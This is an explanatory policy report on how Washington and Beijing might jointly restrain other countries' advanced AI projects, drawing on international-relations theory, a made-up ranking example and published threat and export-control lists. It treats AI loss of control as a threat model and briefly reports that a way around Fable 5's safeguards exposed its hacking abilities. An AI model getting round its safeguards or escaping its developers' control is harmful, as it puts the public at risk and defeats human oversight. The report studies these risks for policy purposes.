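# US and Chinese disagreement over which other countries' AI projects are dangerous

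## What would joint US–Chinese policing of other countries' AI involve?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and some heads of AI companies fear that much stronger systems could do catastrophic harm, and several proposals would have the two governments agree to limit or halt the most dangerous work. A deal that bound only those two countries would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so the proposals would also have Washington and Beijing restrain them.

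People fear two kinds of harm from AI. Loss of control means that an AI system does damage and its developers can no longer direct or stop it. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do damage, for instance by attacking computer networks or designing a pathogen.

From here on, a third-party project means an effort by a state, firm or group outside the United States and China to build advanced AI. Joint enforcement means action that Washington and Beijing agree to take to slow or stop such a project, including refusing to export chips, imposing sanctions or using force. The target list is the set of projects or actors that both governments agree to treat as dangerous enough to act against. Neither government has published such a list or any ranking of other countries' AI projects by danger, so any claim about how either would rank them is an inference from documents, conduct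 and precedent.

### Why a limit for two would have to bind everyone

The argument for policing other countries' AI depends on how quickly the next developer in line could catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, proposes that governments forbid superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together and everyone else continued, it estimates that the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". It therefore concludes that a halt "must extend to all countries".

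If a halt froze the frontier, developers behind it would need less computing power each year to catch up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall by two-thirds each year, which would leave about an eightieth after four years. A country without enough chips to train a frontier model in the year of the halt might therefore match that model a few years later with the same chips. Progress also comes in jumps. By another estimate they quote, the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of progress. The trend depends on continued research, so a halt that stopped American and Chinese research would presumably slow it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training.

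The "couple of years" is the time in which a third party could reach the point where the leaders stopped. That would still be some way short of building superintelligence, and they concede that it is unclear how long the rest would take.

The argument also assumes that "any actor building ASI, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Scher and colleagues believe this because they expect ASI's makers to lose control of it whatever their intentions. A government that agrees has as much reason to stop a friend as an enemy. But if a government worries chiefly about misuse, or about losing a military advantage, it will find reasons to stop some projects and leave others alone, depending on who is building the system.

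### How far behind the rest of the world is

Scher and colleagues took their catching-up times from a 2025 comparison of countries by Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores AI models. The figures date from about a year before the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Both the leading countries and those behind them have released new models since the comparison.

President Donald Trump gave a larger figure for the American lead over China in September 2026, when he told reporters that it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and added that some people put it at two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He offered this as a reason for not opening American technology to China, and he cited no measurement. The size of the lead still affects how threatening other countries' projects look to each government. Suppose that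 the best developers elsewhere trail the United States by two years. If China trails by six months, it is a year and a half ahead of them. If China trails by a year and a half, it is only six months ahead, and a project that seems remote to officials in Washington is a close competitor to officials in Beijing. The two estimates of the American lead come from different years and different methods, so this comparison shows only how much depends on a number that nobody has settled.

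Other countries' AI projects depend on foreign suppliers most for hardware. Frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues base much of their plan on the small number of suppliers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" and reports him saying that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced one China can buy under licence. If he is right, the United States can already deny a third party the best hardware on its own. China's consent matters more as its own chips improve, because buyers refused by Washington can then turn to China.

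Counting chips by country would not show whose projects they serve, because a data centre in a third country may be training a local model, an American one or a Chinese one. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Four days later, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try. If he carries this out, third countries will have access to less computing power, and Beijing will have had no say in the decision.

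### What the enforcers would have to do

Scher and colleagues would start by offering security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, to states that join their agreement. They expect nearly all governments to sign once the US and China have. Members would control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay out, then turn to diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider were still working towards superintelligence, members could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means.

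Washington and Beijing must agree at each of these steps. The first is finding the project. The draft relies on intelligence agencies to locate chips and leaves the United States and China each free to verify independently, but two agencies that do not trust each other may reach different findings about the same building. The governments must then judge whether the project is dangerous enough, choose a measure, and share its cost. Whichever of them is the project's patron (the power that supplies, protects or speaks for the weaker state) must give up that role, at least in this matter. The draft puts the agreement under an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. With only two members, neither can be outvoted, so if one objects to a target, either nothing happens or the other acts alone, which is no longer joint enforcement.

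States that join would also remain under suspicion. Scher and colleagues count both covert, state-backed projects inside member countries and countries that never join as threats to the agreement.

They believe that a "very ASI-concerned coalition" under the two powers could absorb or suppress other developers, but they also write that in mid-2025 neither government was concerned enough to agree to a halt. How much of this joint policing is realistic therefore depends on whether both governments become more concerned.

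### Sabotage in place of a treaty

On another view, the great powers would restrain one another through threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that any state that seeks dominance through AI will face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. They argue that states will foresee this and avoid pushing too far. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also expect states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it.

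Deterrence of this sort works on actors who weigh consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a second task, keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Rivals can share this goal while still threatening each other, much as nuclear rivals have both wanted to keep bombs from spreading.

This requires less of Washington and Beijing than a treaty would, because neither needs the other's permission to sabotage a project it fears. But many of the countries with serious AI ambitions are neither superpowers nor pariahs, and the theory gives the two governments no common rule for dealing with them. If either government disabled a data centre in a country the other protects, the other would have to decide whether to treat the act as policing or as an attack.

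Loss of control further complicates the distinction between rational and rogue actors, because a careful government can lose control of a system too. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the strategy and is now chief AI officer at Meta, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, a project's danger does not depend on whether its owner can be deterred.

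### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but made no joint commitment. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, compares that pledge with the military understanding of 2026.

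Talks resumed under Trump when he visited Beijing in May 2026. After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). During the preparations, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China signed up 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, as AI partners at a conference in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026).

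The dialogue took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls it the first between the two countries, although this leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. At the summit, the governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence"), which was to meet again by November, and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Trump meanwhile told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk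 after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that technical-level conversations had taken place but that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). All of this concerns how the two countries handle their own systems and avoid misreading each other.

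Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human decision. VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions only guarding against AI safety risks and keeping the technology under human control. Xi asked for more "communication and coordination" against those risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

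Trump's own position is less clear. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details. The two statements are consistent if he rejects a worldwide body but accepts a private arrangement between two leaders. Joint enforcement could take the form of such an arrangement, but it would still presuppose a limit that the enforcers keep themselves. If the United States refused to slow its own AI development while stopping other countries', third parties and Beijing would have good reason to see the policing as protection of the American lead.

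Xi's request for coordination is not an offer of joint enforcement either. At the Shanghai conference he urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities, and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. China seeks influence by spreading AI, so it would have to reverse part of that policy before it could help deny the technology to others.

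The reported results of these meetings include neither joint enforcement nor a list of third parties. When the two governments did speak together about another country, it was about nuclear weapons. In September, both said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop them. Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, during the November trip, but the only result KJZZ reported was an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

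The next meeting is due at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Xi plans to attend, according to Trump's remarks in AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian news report. Rubio expected AI to come up there. Tariffs will too, because the two leaders have left the planned cuts in import duties and the future of their trade truce for that meeting.

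## Why would two governments rank the same AI project differently?

Two governments can have the same facts about a data centre and still disagree about how dangerous it is. For decades, political scientists have studied the similar question of why a state fears some countries' armies and nuclear weapons and hardly worries about others'. Answers from three American scholars, Stephen Walt, Alexander Wendt and Matthew Kroenig, are relevant to how Washington and Beijing would rank other countries' AI projects. They developed those answers to explain alliances, international conflict and the spread of nuclear weapons, so most of what follows about AI is inference.

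### Power and threat

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) argued that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, whereas traditional balance-of-power theory holds that they ally against the strongest. A state's power adds to the threat it poses, but so do its proximity, its means to attack, and how others perceive its intentions.

Walt's chief illustration is the Cold War. The United States and its allies had considerably greater combined capabilities than the Soviet Union and its allies, so if states simply opposed the stronger side, many of them should have drifted towards Moscow. They didn't, Walt explains, because they were balancing against threats, and more of them felt threatened by the Soviet Union. He also concludes that states resist a threatening power far more often than they side with it, and that a shared ideology is a weaker reason to ally than a shared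 threat. Some ideologies even divide their followers, as communism divided the Soviet Union and China.

Two of Walt's four sources of threat, overall power and offensive capability, should look much the same from Washington and Beijing. Both governments can estimate a country's wealth, count its chips, and test how well a released model breaks into computers. The other two, distance and intentions, depend on which government is judging. A country on China's border is an ocean away from the United States, and a government friendly to one power may be hostile to the other. If Walt is right about ideology, a shared form of government would be a poor guide to which projects either power would tolerate.

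Proximity may matter less with AI than with armies. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that pipelines and water plants were always open to physical attack, but that the barriers to physical attack were higher than those to an attack over a network. A hostile group with a capable AI system would not need to be near its target. Proximity would still matter where a government could combine AI with troops, as in a border dispute.

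Perceived intentions are the weak point of the theory. Walt's introduction names the four sources of threat but gives no rule for weighing them when they conflict. An analyst who already knows that two states are enemies can always say that each perceived hostile intentions in the other, and then the theory only restates the enmity it was meant to explain. To avoid this, the analyst needs evidence of what officials believed before they chose sides, such as speeches, strategy papers or intelligence assessments. The same caution applies to predicting American or Chinese rankings. If Washington sanctions a country's AI laboratory, that shows Washington objects to the laboratory, but not whether the reason is fear of its owner, of the technology or of China.

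### What friendship changes

The best-known illustration of how much the owner matters is Wendt's observation, in *Constructing International Politics* (1995), that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. The British are friends of the United States and the North Koreans are not, and friendship and enmity depend on what the two sides have come to understand about each other.

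Wendt was replying to John Mearsheimer, a realist who explained states' behaviour largely by their material capabilities and their uncertainty about one another. Wendt expected realists to agree with him about the British weapons, but argued that they couldn't explain why with their theory, because they considered the weapons and left out the relationship between the states. Wendt is a constructivist, meaning he thinks states' interests come partly from shared knowledge and habits of dealing with one another, and that these also give money and weapons their significance.

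The useful part of his argument here is that friendship is a relationship between two particular states, not a property of a laboratory. If the United States and China have different friends, they can rank the same projects in opposite orders without either getting a fact wrong. Neither more intelligence gathering nor a joint panel of engineers would settle that kind of disagreement.

Relationships between states also change with how the states behave. Wendt describes how one state's military build-up leads others to arm, until each side treats the other's hostility as fixed. He thinks this can also reverse, and cites the Soviet Union's efforts to reassure its opponents in the late 1980s. A ranking of AI projects would therefore reflect relationships at one moment. A change of government in one country could move its laboratory up Washington's list and down Beijing's in the same month, even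 if nothing inside the laboratory had changed.

That possibility is also a reason to doubt how far friendship should reassure anyone, because chips and trained models can outlast the government that acquired them. Wendt agrees with Mearsheimer that no state can be fully certain of another's intentions, but he denies that much follows from this. He writes that he cannot be certain of his own safety when he walks to class, and that possibility is different from probability. This is a good reply for dangers that a country can survive and correct, but it is weaker for a technology that might do irreversible harm the first time something goes wrong, since even a small chance of that deserves attention.

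The comparison between British and North Korean weapons has a more basic limit, because it assumes that the British government decides whether anyone fires British weapons. Once an AI system has escaped its developers' control, the good intentions of the government that paid for it no longer protect anybody, so five hundred British systems would pose a greater danger of this kind than five North Korean ones.

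### Freedom to use force

Kroenig's explanation is based on what a powerful state stands to lose, not on friendship. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) argues that the spread of nuclear weapons mainly hurts states that could otherwise invade the country that gets them. Kroenig considers a state powerful relative to another country if it could put troops on that country's soil.

A state that could invade a weaker country loses in five ways when that country gets the bomb. It may no longer dare to intervene there, and its threats to do so lose credibility. A crisis in the region may drag it in, because it has the means to intervene. It has to divert diplomats, soldiers and spies to the problem. And its promises of protection, which give it influence over allies, matter less to countries with their own arsenals. A state that could never have invaded has little to lose in these ways, and may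 gain if the new weapons constrain a stronger rival.

An earlier working paper, *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (Kroenig 2009), applied this idea to an old debate. Optimists had said that more nuclear states might make the world safer, and pessimists that they would make it more dangerous. Kroenig thought both sides had neglected to ask which countries would be safer and which would be in more danger. The following year he used his answer to explain a disagreement over Iran that frustrated the United States. Officials in Washington supposed that Russia and China held back from pressing Tehran because of trade, or because they had not grasped the danger. Kroenig thought Russia and China were middle powers that a distant nuclear state did not greatly threaten, and that they might even welcome the constraint on the United States.

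Wendt's remark suggests a rival prediction, that states will try to stop their enemies from getting the bomb and mind less when their friends do. Kroenig later tested that prediction against his own, using the record of great-power policy on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2000. He found some support for both, but the ability to project force explained the record significantly better than friendship did. This finding is worth taking seriously partly because the United States has pressured friends as well as enemies not to acquire nuclear weapons. It has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt and reverse their spread, as Gavin wrote in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015).

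If AI had the same effect, the United States, which can send forces to most of the world, would have reason to oppose strong AI projects in most of the world. China would object most to projects close to home, and might tolerate distant ones or help them if they hindered American forces. The two governments would object to the same projects mainly in Asia, within reach of both militaries.

In 2010, though, Kroenig described China as a middle power with a limited sphere of influence. His logic implies that a state objects more to proliferation as its military reach grows. If China could send troops farther, it would have more to lose from strong AI in distant countries, and its list of dangerous projects should come to look more like Washington's. The theory therefore predicts that the two governments disagree now but will disagree less if China's military reach keeps growing.

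It also leaves open what states do about the dangers they see. *Literature Review* (2021), a chapter in the book *State Responses to Nuclear Proliferation*, examines why states that could all destroy a proliferator's nuclear facilities sometimes do nothing, sometimes attack and sometimes rely on threats and bargaining. Ability alone cannot explain the difference, since they all have it. Two governments could both rank the same AI project as the most dangerous, and one might still prefer to wait.

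Kroenig's argument about nuclear weapons may also not apply to AI. A nuclear weapon deters an invader because it can destroy a city, and a country can hide a few of them. An advanced AI system might deter an invader if it could cripple the invader's power grid or design weapons quickly. But it runs on chips in large buildings, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack if they have to. If an AI project doesn't protect a small state from invasion, the reason Kroenig gives for opposing it no longer applies.

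Kroenig has since written about AI directly. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) argued that states mostly use new military technology for aims they already had. He expects AI and other new technologies to strengthen stability if the United States and its allies adopt them, and to endanger it if Russia or China gets a military advantage from them. He therefore urges Washington and its partners to keep destabilising technology from "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to overturn the existing order. The owner's ambitions matter here, much as in Walt. An official in Beijing could accept the whole argument except its judgment of which country has the dangerous ambitions, and would end up with nearly the reverse list.

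### Three dangers in one project

Walt, Wendt and Kroenig all write about weapons that stay in their owners' hands. An AI project could do harm in other ways, and the disagreement between the US and China depends a good deal on which harm they have in mind.

Scher and colleagues base their case for a worldwide halt on the danger of losing control of AI, which depends on the competence of a project's owner and not on its alliances. A government that feared only this would consider how capable a project was likely to become and how well its engineers understood what they were building. American and Chinese officials asking those questions might reach the same answers.

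Who is at risk from misuse depends on the owner's friends and enemies, so the theories of Walt and Wendt apply most directly here. Perry World House warns that capable language models could spread sensitive information, such as recipes for weapons of mass destruction, and also covers attacks on infrastructure. A state with those abilities endangers its enemies first. Some misuse would threaten everyone, such as a terrorist group releasing a pathogen that spreads between countries, and the two governments would again have similar fears. Kroenig's lost freedom of action also counts as misuse from a would-be invader's point of view, because the owner would be deliberately using AI against the invader.

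Leakage occurs when chips, models or know-how pass from a third-party project to the rival great power. It is most likely in a hedging state, one that keeps useful ties with both Washington and Beijing. Fear of leakage seems to have motivated the American restrictions of November 2026 on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Kroenig's advice to keep new technology from revisionist powers reflects a similar worry. Only one side fears any particular leak, because the other benefits from it. Misuse can give the two governments different priorities, but they want opposite outcomes on leakage, so Beijing would have no reason to help close a project from which it was learning.

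Most projects would carry all three dangers. A laboratory in a hedging state might be careless about safety, sell its services to one power's enemies, and secretly give the other power's engineers access. Officials who called it "dangerous" at a summit could each mean something different, and would discover this only when choosing a remedy. Stricter safety rules, for example, would reduce the first danger but not the third.

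### An invented example

A small calculation shows how the mix of dangers can change the rankings. Everything in it is made up, including the five projects V, W, X, Y and Z, and the numbers carry no information about real countries. Suppose that a government P judges the danger of a project by the formula

P's danger = c × (A + M)

Here c is the chance that the project reaches a dangerous level of capability. A is the harm that loss of control would do to everyone, so it is the same for both powers. To keep things simple, A is also the same for every project. M is the harm that misuse or leakage would do to P in particular, and it differs between the United States and China.

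V is a US ally, W is close to China, X is not close to any great power, and Y leans towards the United States. Both powers dislike Z, but it is a group with few chips and little chance of success.

| Project | c | M for US | M for China | US danger, A = 0 | China's danger, A = 0 | US danger, A = 20 | China's danger, A = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.4 | 1 | 7 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
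| W | 0.2 | 8 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| X | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Z | 0.05 | 9 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.25 |

If neither government worries about loss of control, A is 0. For V, Washington then gets 0.4 × (0 + 1) = 0.4 and Beijing gets 0.4 × (0 + 7) = 2.8. The same calculation for the other projects gives a ranking, from most to least dangerous, of W, X, Z, V, Y for Washington and V, Y, X, Z, W for Beijing.

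Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The calculation starts by squaring the gap between each project's two ranks and adding up the squares. Washington ranks V fourth and Beijing ranks it first, a gap of 3. The gaps for W, X, Y and Z are 4, 1, 3 and 1, so the squares add up to 9 + 16 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 36. For five projects, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 36) / (5 × 24) = −0.8.

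If each government acts against any project whose danger is 1 or more, Washington will target W and X, and Beijing will target V and Y. The two lists don't overlap, even though neither government has misjudged any project.

Now suppose both governments believe that loss of control would be a disaster, so A is 20 for both. Washington's figure for V becomes 0.4 × (20 + 1) = 8.4, and Beijing's 0.4 × (20 + 7) = 10.8. Washington's order is now V, X, W, Y, Z and Beijing's is V, X, Y, W, Z. Only the positions of W and Y differ, each by one rank, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / 120 = 0.9.

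Every project, even Z, is now above the old line of 1, so two governments that kept to that line would agree to act against all five. They would probably lack the means or the will to do that, so suppose they raise the line to 5. Both governments then list V and X, but Washington also lists W and Beijing also lists Y.

When A is large, the common part of the sum is much larger than the rest, so the order depends mostly on c, which both governments estimate alike in this example. W and Y have the same c, so their order depends on M however large A becomes, and the correlation never rises above 0.9.

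Agreeing on a list of dangerous projects requires much less shared fear of losing control than agreeing on their order. If the line stays at 1 and A rises from 0, X enters Beijing's list when A reaches about 0.33, and V enters Washington's when A reaches 1.5. But Washington puts V first only once A passes 8, the harm it expects from W, which is the more likely of the two projects it most fears for misuse or leakage. Governments that took loss of control only moderately seriously could therefore agree on a couple of targets and still disagree about which to deal with first.

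Both governments also have to take loss of control seriously. If Beijing sets A at 20 while Washington leaves it at 0, the correlation between their rankings is −0.3. Scientific evidence about loss of control could narrow that gap, because A does not depend on alliances. Evidence about M would be much harder to share, because each government would have to explain which countries it expects to fight.

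The example probably understates the conflict because it leaves out any benefit to either power. Suppose W is passing American technology to China, so that M for China is −3 instead of 1. If A is 0, Beijing's figure is 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6, and Beijing would like W to succeed. If A is 20, the figure is 0.2 × (20 − 3) = 3.4, and Beijing would see W as a danger on balance, though a smaller one than if M were 1.

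### When the ally comes first

In the second case both governments rank V's project as the most dangerous, but V is an American ally. The formula measures danger but not the consequences of acting against it. If Washington cut off V's chips or sabotaged its data centre, the United States might lose military bases, intelligence or a market, and other American allies would fear the same treatment.

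Suppose Washington puts this cost at 5. Acting would remove a danger of 8.4, for a net gain of 3.4, which is below the 5 Washington requires before it acts. V therefore drops off the American list, even though Washington's view of the danger hasn't changed. Only X remains on both lists, partly because nobody protects it. Beijing, with 10.8 at stake, could still act alone against V. Washington might well use vetoes, trade or arms to protect V (called shielding here). The two powers would then be opposing each other over a project that both consider dangerous.

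Historians of nuclear policy disagree about how much favour allies get. Rabinowitz and Miller studied American efforts to restrain the nuclear programmes of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. Reviewing their research in a forum at ISSF, which discusses new work on international security, Macdonald concluded that Washington had gone further to restrain these programmes than people often think, but that the older view, in which it was less tough on geopolitically valuable allies, was still partly right. On that reading, alliance makes pressure milder but does not always prevent it.

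A patron also has better tools than anyone else for stopping a client's AI project. Kroenig noted that superpowers trying to stop other states from exporting nuclear technology succeed most often with countries that depend on them for security. By the same reasoning, Washington could probably halt V by threatening to withdraw its protection, while Beijing would need sanctions or force.

This suggests a trade in which each government stops its own friend's project. If Washington halted V and Beijing halted W, Washington would be rid of 8.4 + 5.6 = 14 units of danger and Beijing of 10.8 + 4.2 = 15, and each would damage one friendship. Both would do better than by stopping X alone. But each would have to halt its friend's project while relying on the other to do the same, and the government with the most influence over a project is also best placed to help it continue in secret.

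## Whom do Washington and Beijing already name as threats?

Both governments publish papers and trade restrictions that name the countries or companies they fear, distrust or refuse to supply, though neither publishes a ranking of AI projects. The American lists are longer and more explicit. Beijing complains mostly about the United States, so its view of other countries is harder to work out.

### What Washington puts in writing

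The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment is the closest thing to an official American ranking. The latest came out on 18 March 2026, according to a notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The agencies treat competition with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the main strategic challenge, and crime, drug trafficking, migration and terrorism as the immediate threats, according to a summary by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, *The US Intelligence Community's Report* (2026). They also think that selective cooperation among the four states makes each more dangerous, according to ThePrint's *US annual threat assessment focuses on Iran, Pakistan, China and Russia* (2026). The assessment names Pakistan alongside them as a country developing new missiles,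 according to Liberty Nation's commentary *2026 Annual Threat Assessment Released*.

The agencies gave AI more space than in 2024 or 2025. They called it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and named China "the most capable competitor" (Defense One, 2026), but they did not treat AI as a separate threat, as they do hostile states and terrorist groups. China is the only country they single out for its AI, which doesn't help in choosing joint targets because China would be a party to the agreement with the United States. For everyone else, the assessment is evidence of general hostility, and a reader has to guess how much of that extends to AI.

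The president's priorities look different in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which came out about three months before the assessment. According to Homeland Security Today's *Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy*, they include ending the war in Ukraine to restore "strategic stability" with Russia, resisting what the White House considers overreach by the European Union, and taking advantage of a weakened Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking a Trump Twist of the National Security Strategy* notes that the first Trump administration called Russia a chief geopolitical rival. JNS's *US focus on Middle East 'will recede' under 2025 national security strategy* (2025) reports that Israel's security is among the strategy's "core interests" in the Middle East.

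The strategy's Middle East pages present AI as business. The New Arab's *How Trump's National Security Strategy impacts Middle East* notes the value the White House puts on Gulf support for American AI. The intelligence agencies consider Russia a main challenge, while the president wants to restore stability with it. A Chinese negotiator who asked for the American list of threats would therefore need to know which part of the government wrote it.

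### Who may buy American chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sorts countries into groups that determine who needs a licence to receive American technology. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to TechCrunch figures cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows that the group also includes Haiti, Eritrea and the Central African Republic. A country can join because of a civil war or a coup, so membership is little guide to its AI.

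Before November 2026, exporting advanced AI chips to about 40 countries required a US licence, as did exporting them to any company with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule, in force since 19 November, adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips go to an American-owned recipient. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except those to certain preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

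The bureau said it added the five countries because it sees in them "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there might end up serving China. Singapore is friendly to the United States and has close military ties with it, but now needs licences that India and Japan do not. Beijing has good reason to oppose this part of the American list, because it is meant to keep chips from reaching China.

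The rule also requires exporters to get a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. That is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites, and an exporter whose customer will not say who rents its chips is presumed to know of the forbidden use. Commerce can also designate more countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Commerce has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

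None of this requires anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous. A careful laboratory and a reckless one in the same country would face the same licensing rule, as long as neither served Chinese customers.

### Who may use the strongest models

Decisions about who gets access to models come a little closer to a ranking by trust. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, most of them American, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which does not name the countries.

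The Financial Times article *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names 14 of them, citing one unnamed person: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, and Britain's AI Security Institute already had it. The list does not include China, Russia, Israel or any Gulf state. China's absence is unsurprising, but the absence of Israel or the Emirates may mean little because the list is incomplete.

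The selection was also Anthropic's rather than Washington's, although the company worked closely with the US government. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A trusted country with little widely used software could therefore easily be left out.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched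 both models off for everybody.

The trigger for the controls was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which gave access to the hacking abilities of the underlying model. Officials may have feared that a group linked to China would use it, but this explanation rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models in return for security commitments. Anthropic was then still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*.

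The order lasted less than three weeks, so it is weak evidence of settled policy. But it did not exempt the British or the Canadians, which suggests that alliances matter less to Washington when it thinks a dangerous capability is out of control.

### What Beijing puts in writing

In a May 2025 white paper on national security, China's State Council accused "Western anti-China forces" of trying to contain the country, and outside powers of stirring up trouble over Taiwan and the South China Sea. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it criticised American missile defence and alliances, often without naming the United States, and called for international rules on military AI. Neither paper contains anything like the American agencies' list of four hostile states.

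Beijing objects to such lists, at least in technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes ideological dividing lines and exclusive groups that hinder other countries' AI development. Since 2021, China has also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions against undue restrictions on technology for peaceful use. If it signed a joint target list, it would face the same complaint from the developing countries it courts. It could perhaps answer that it objects to exclusive groups and not to safety limits that apply to everyone, but a list of names would make that hard to argue.

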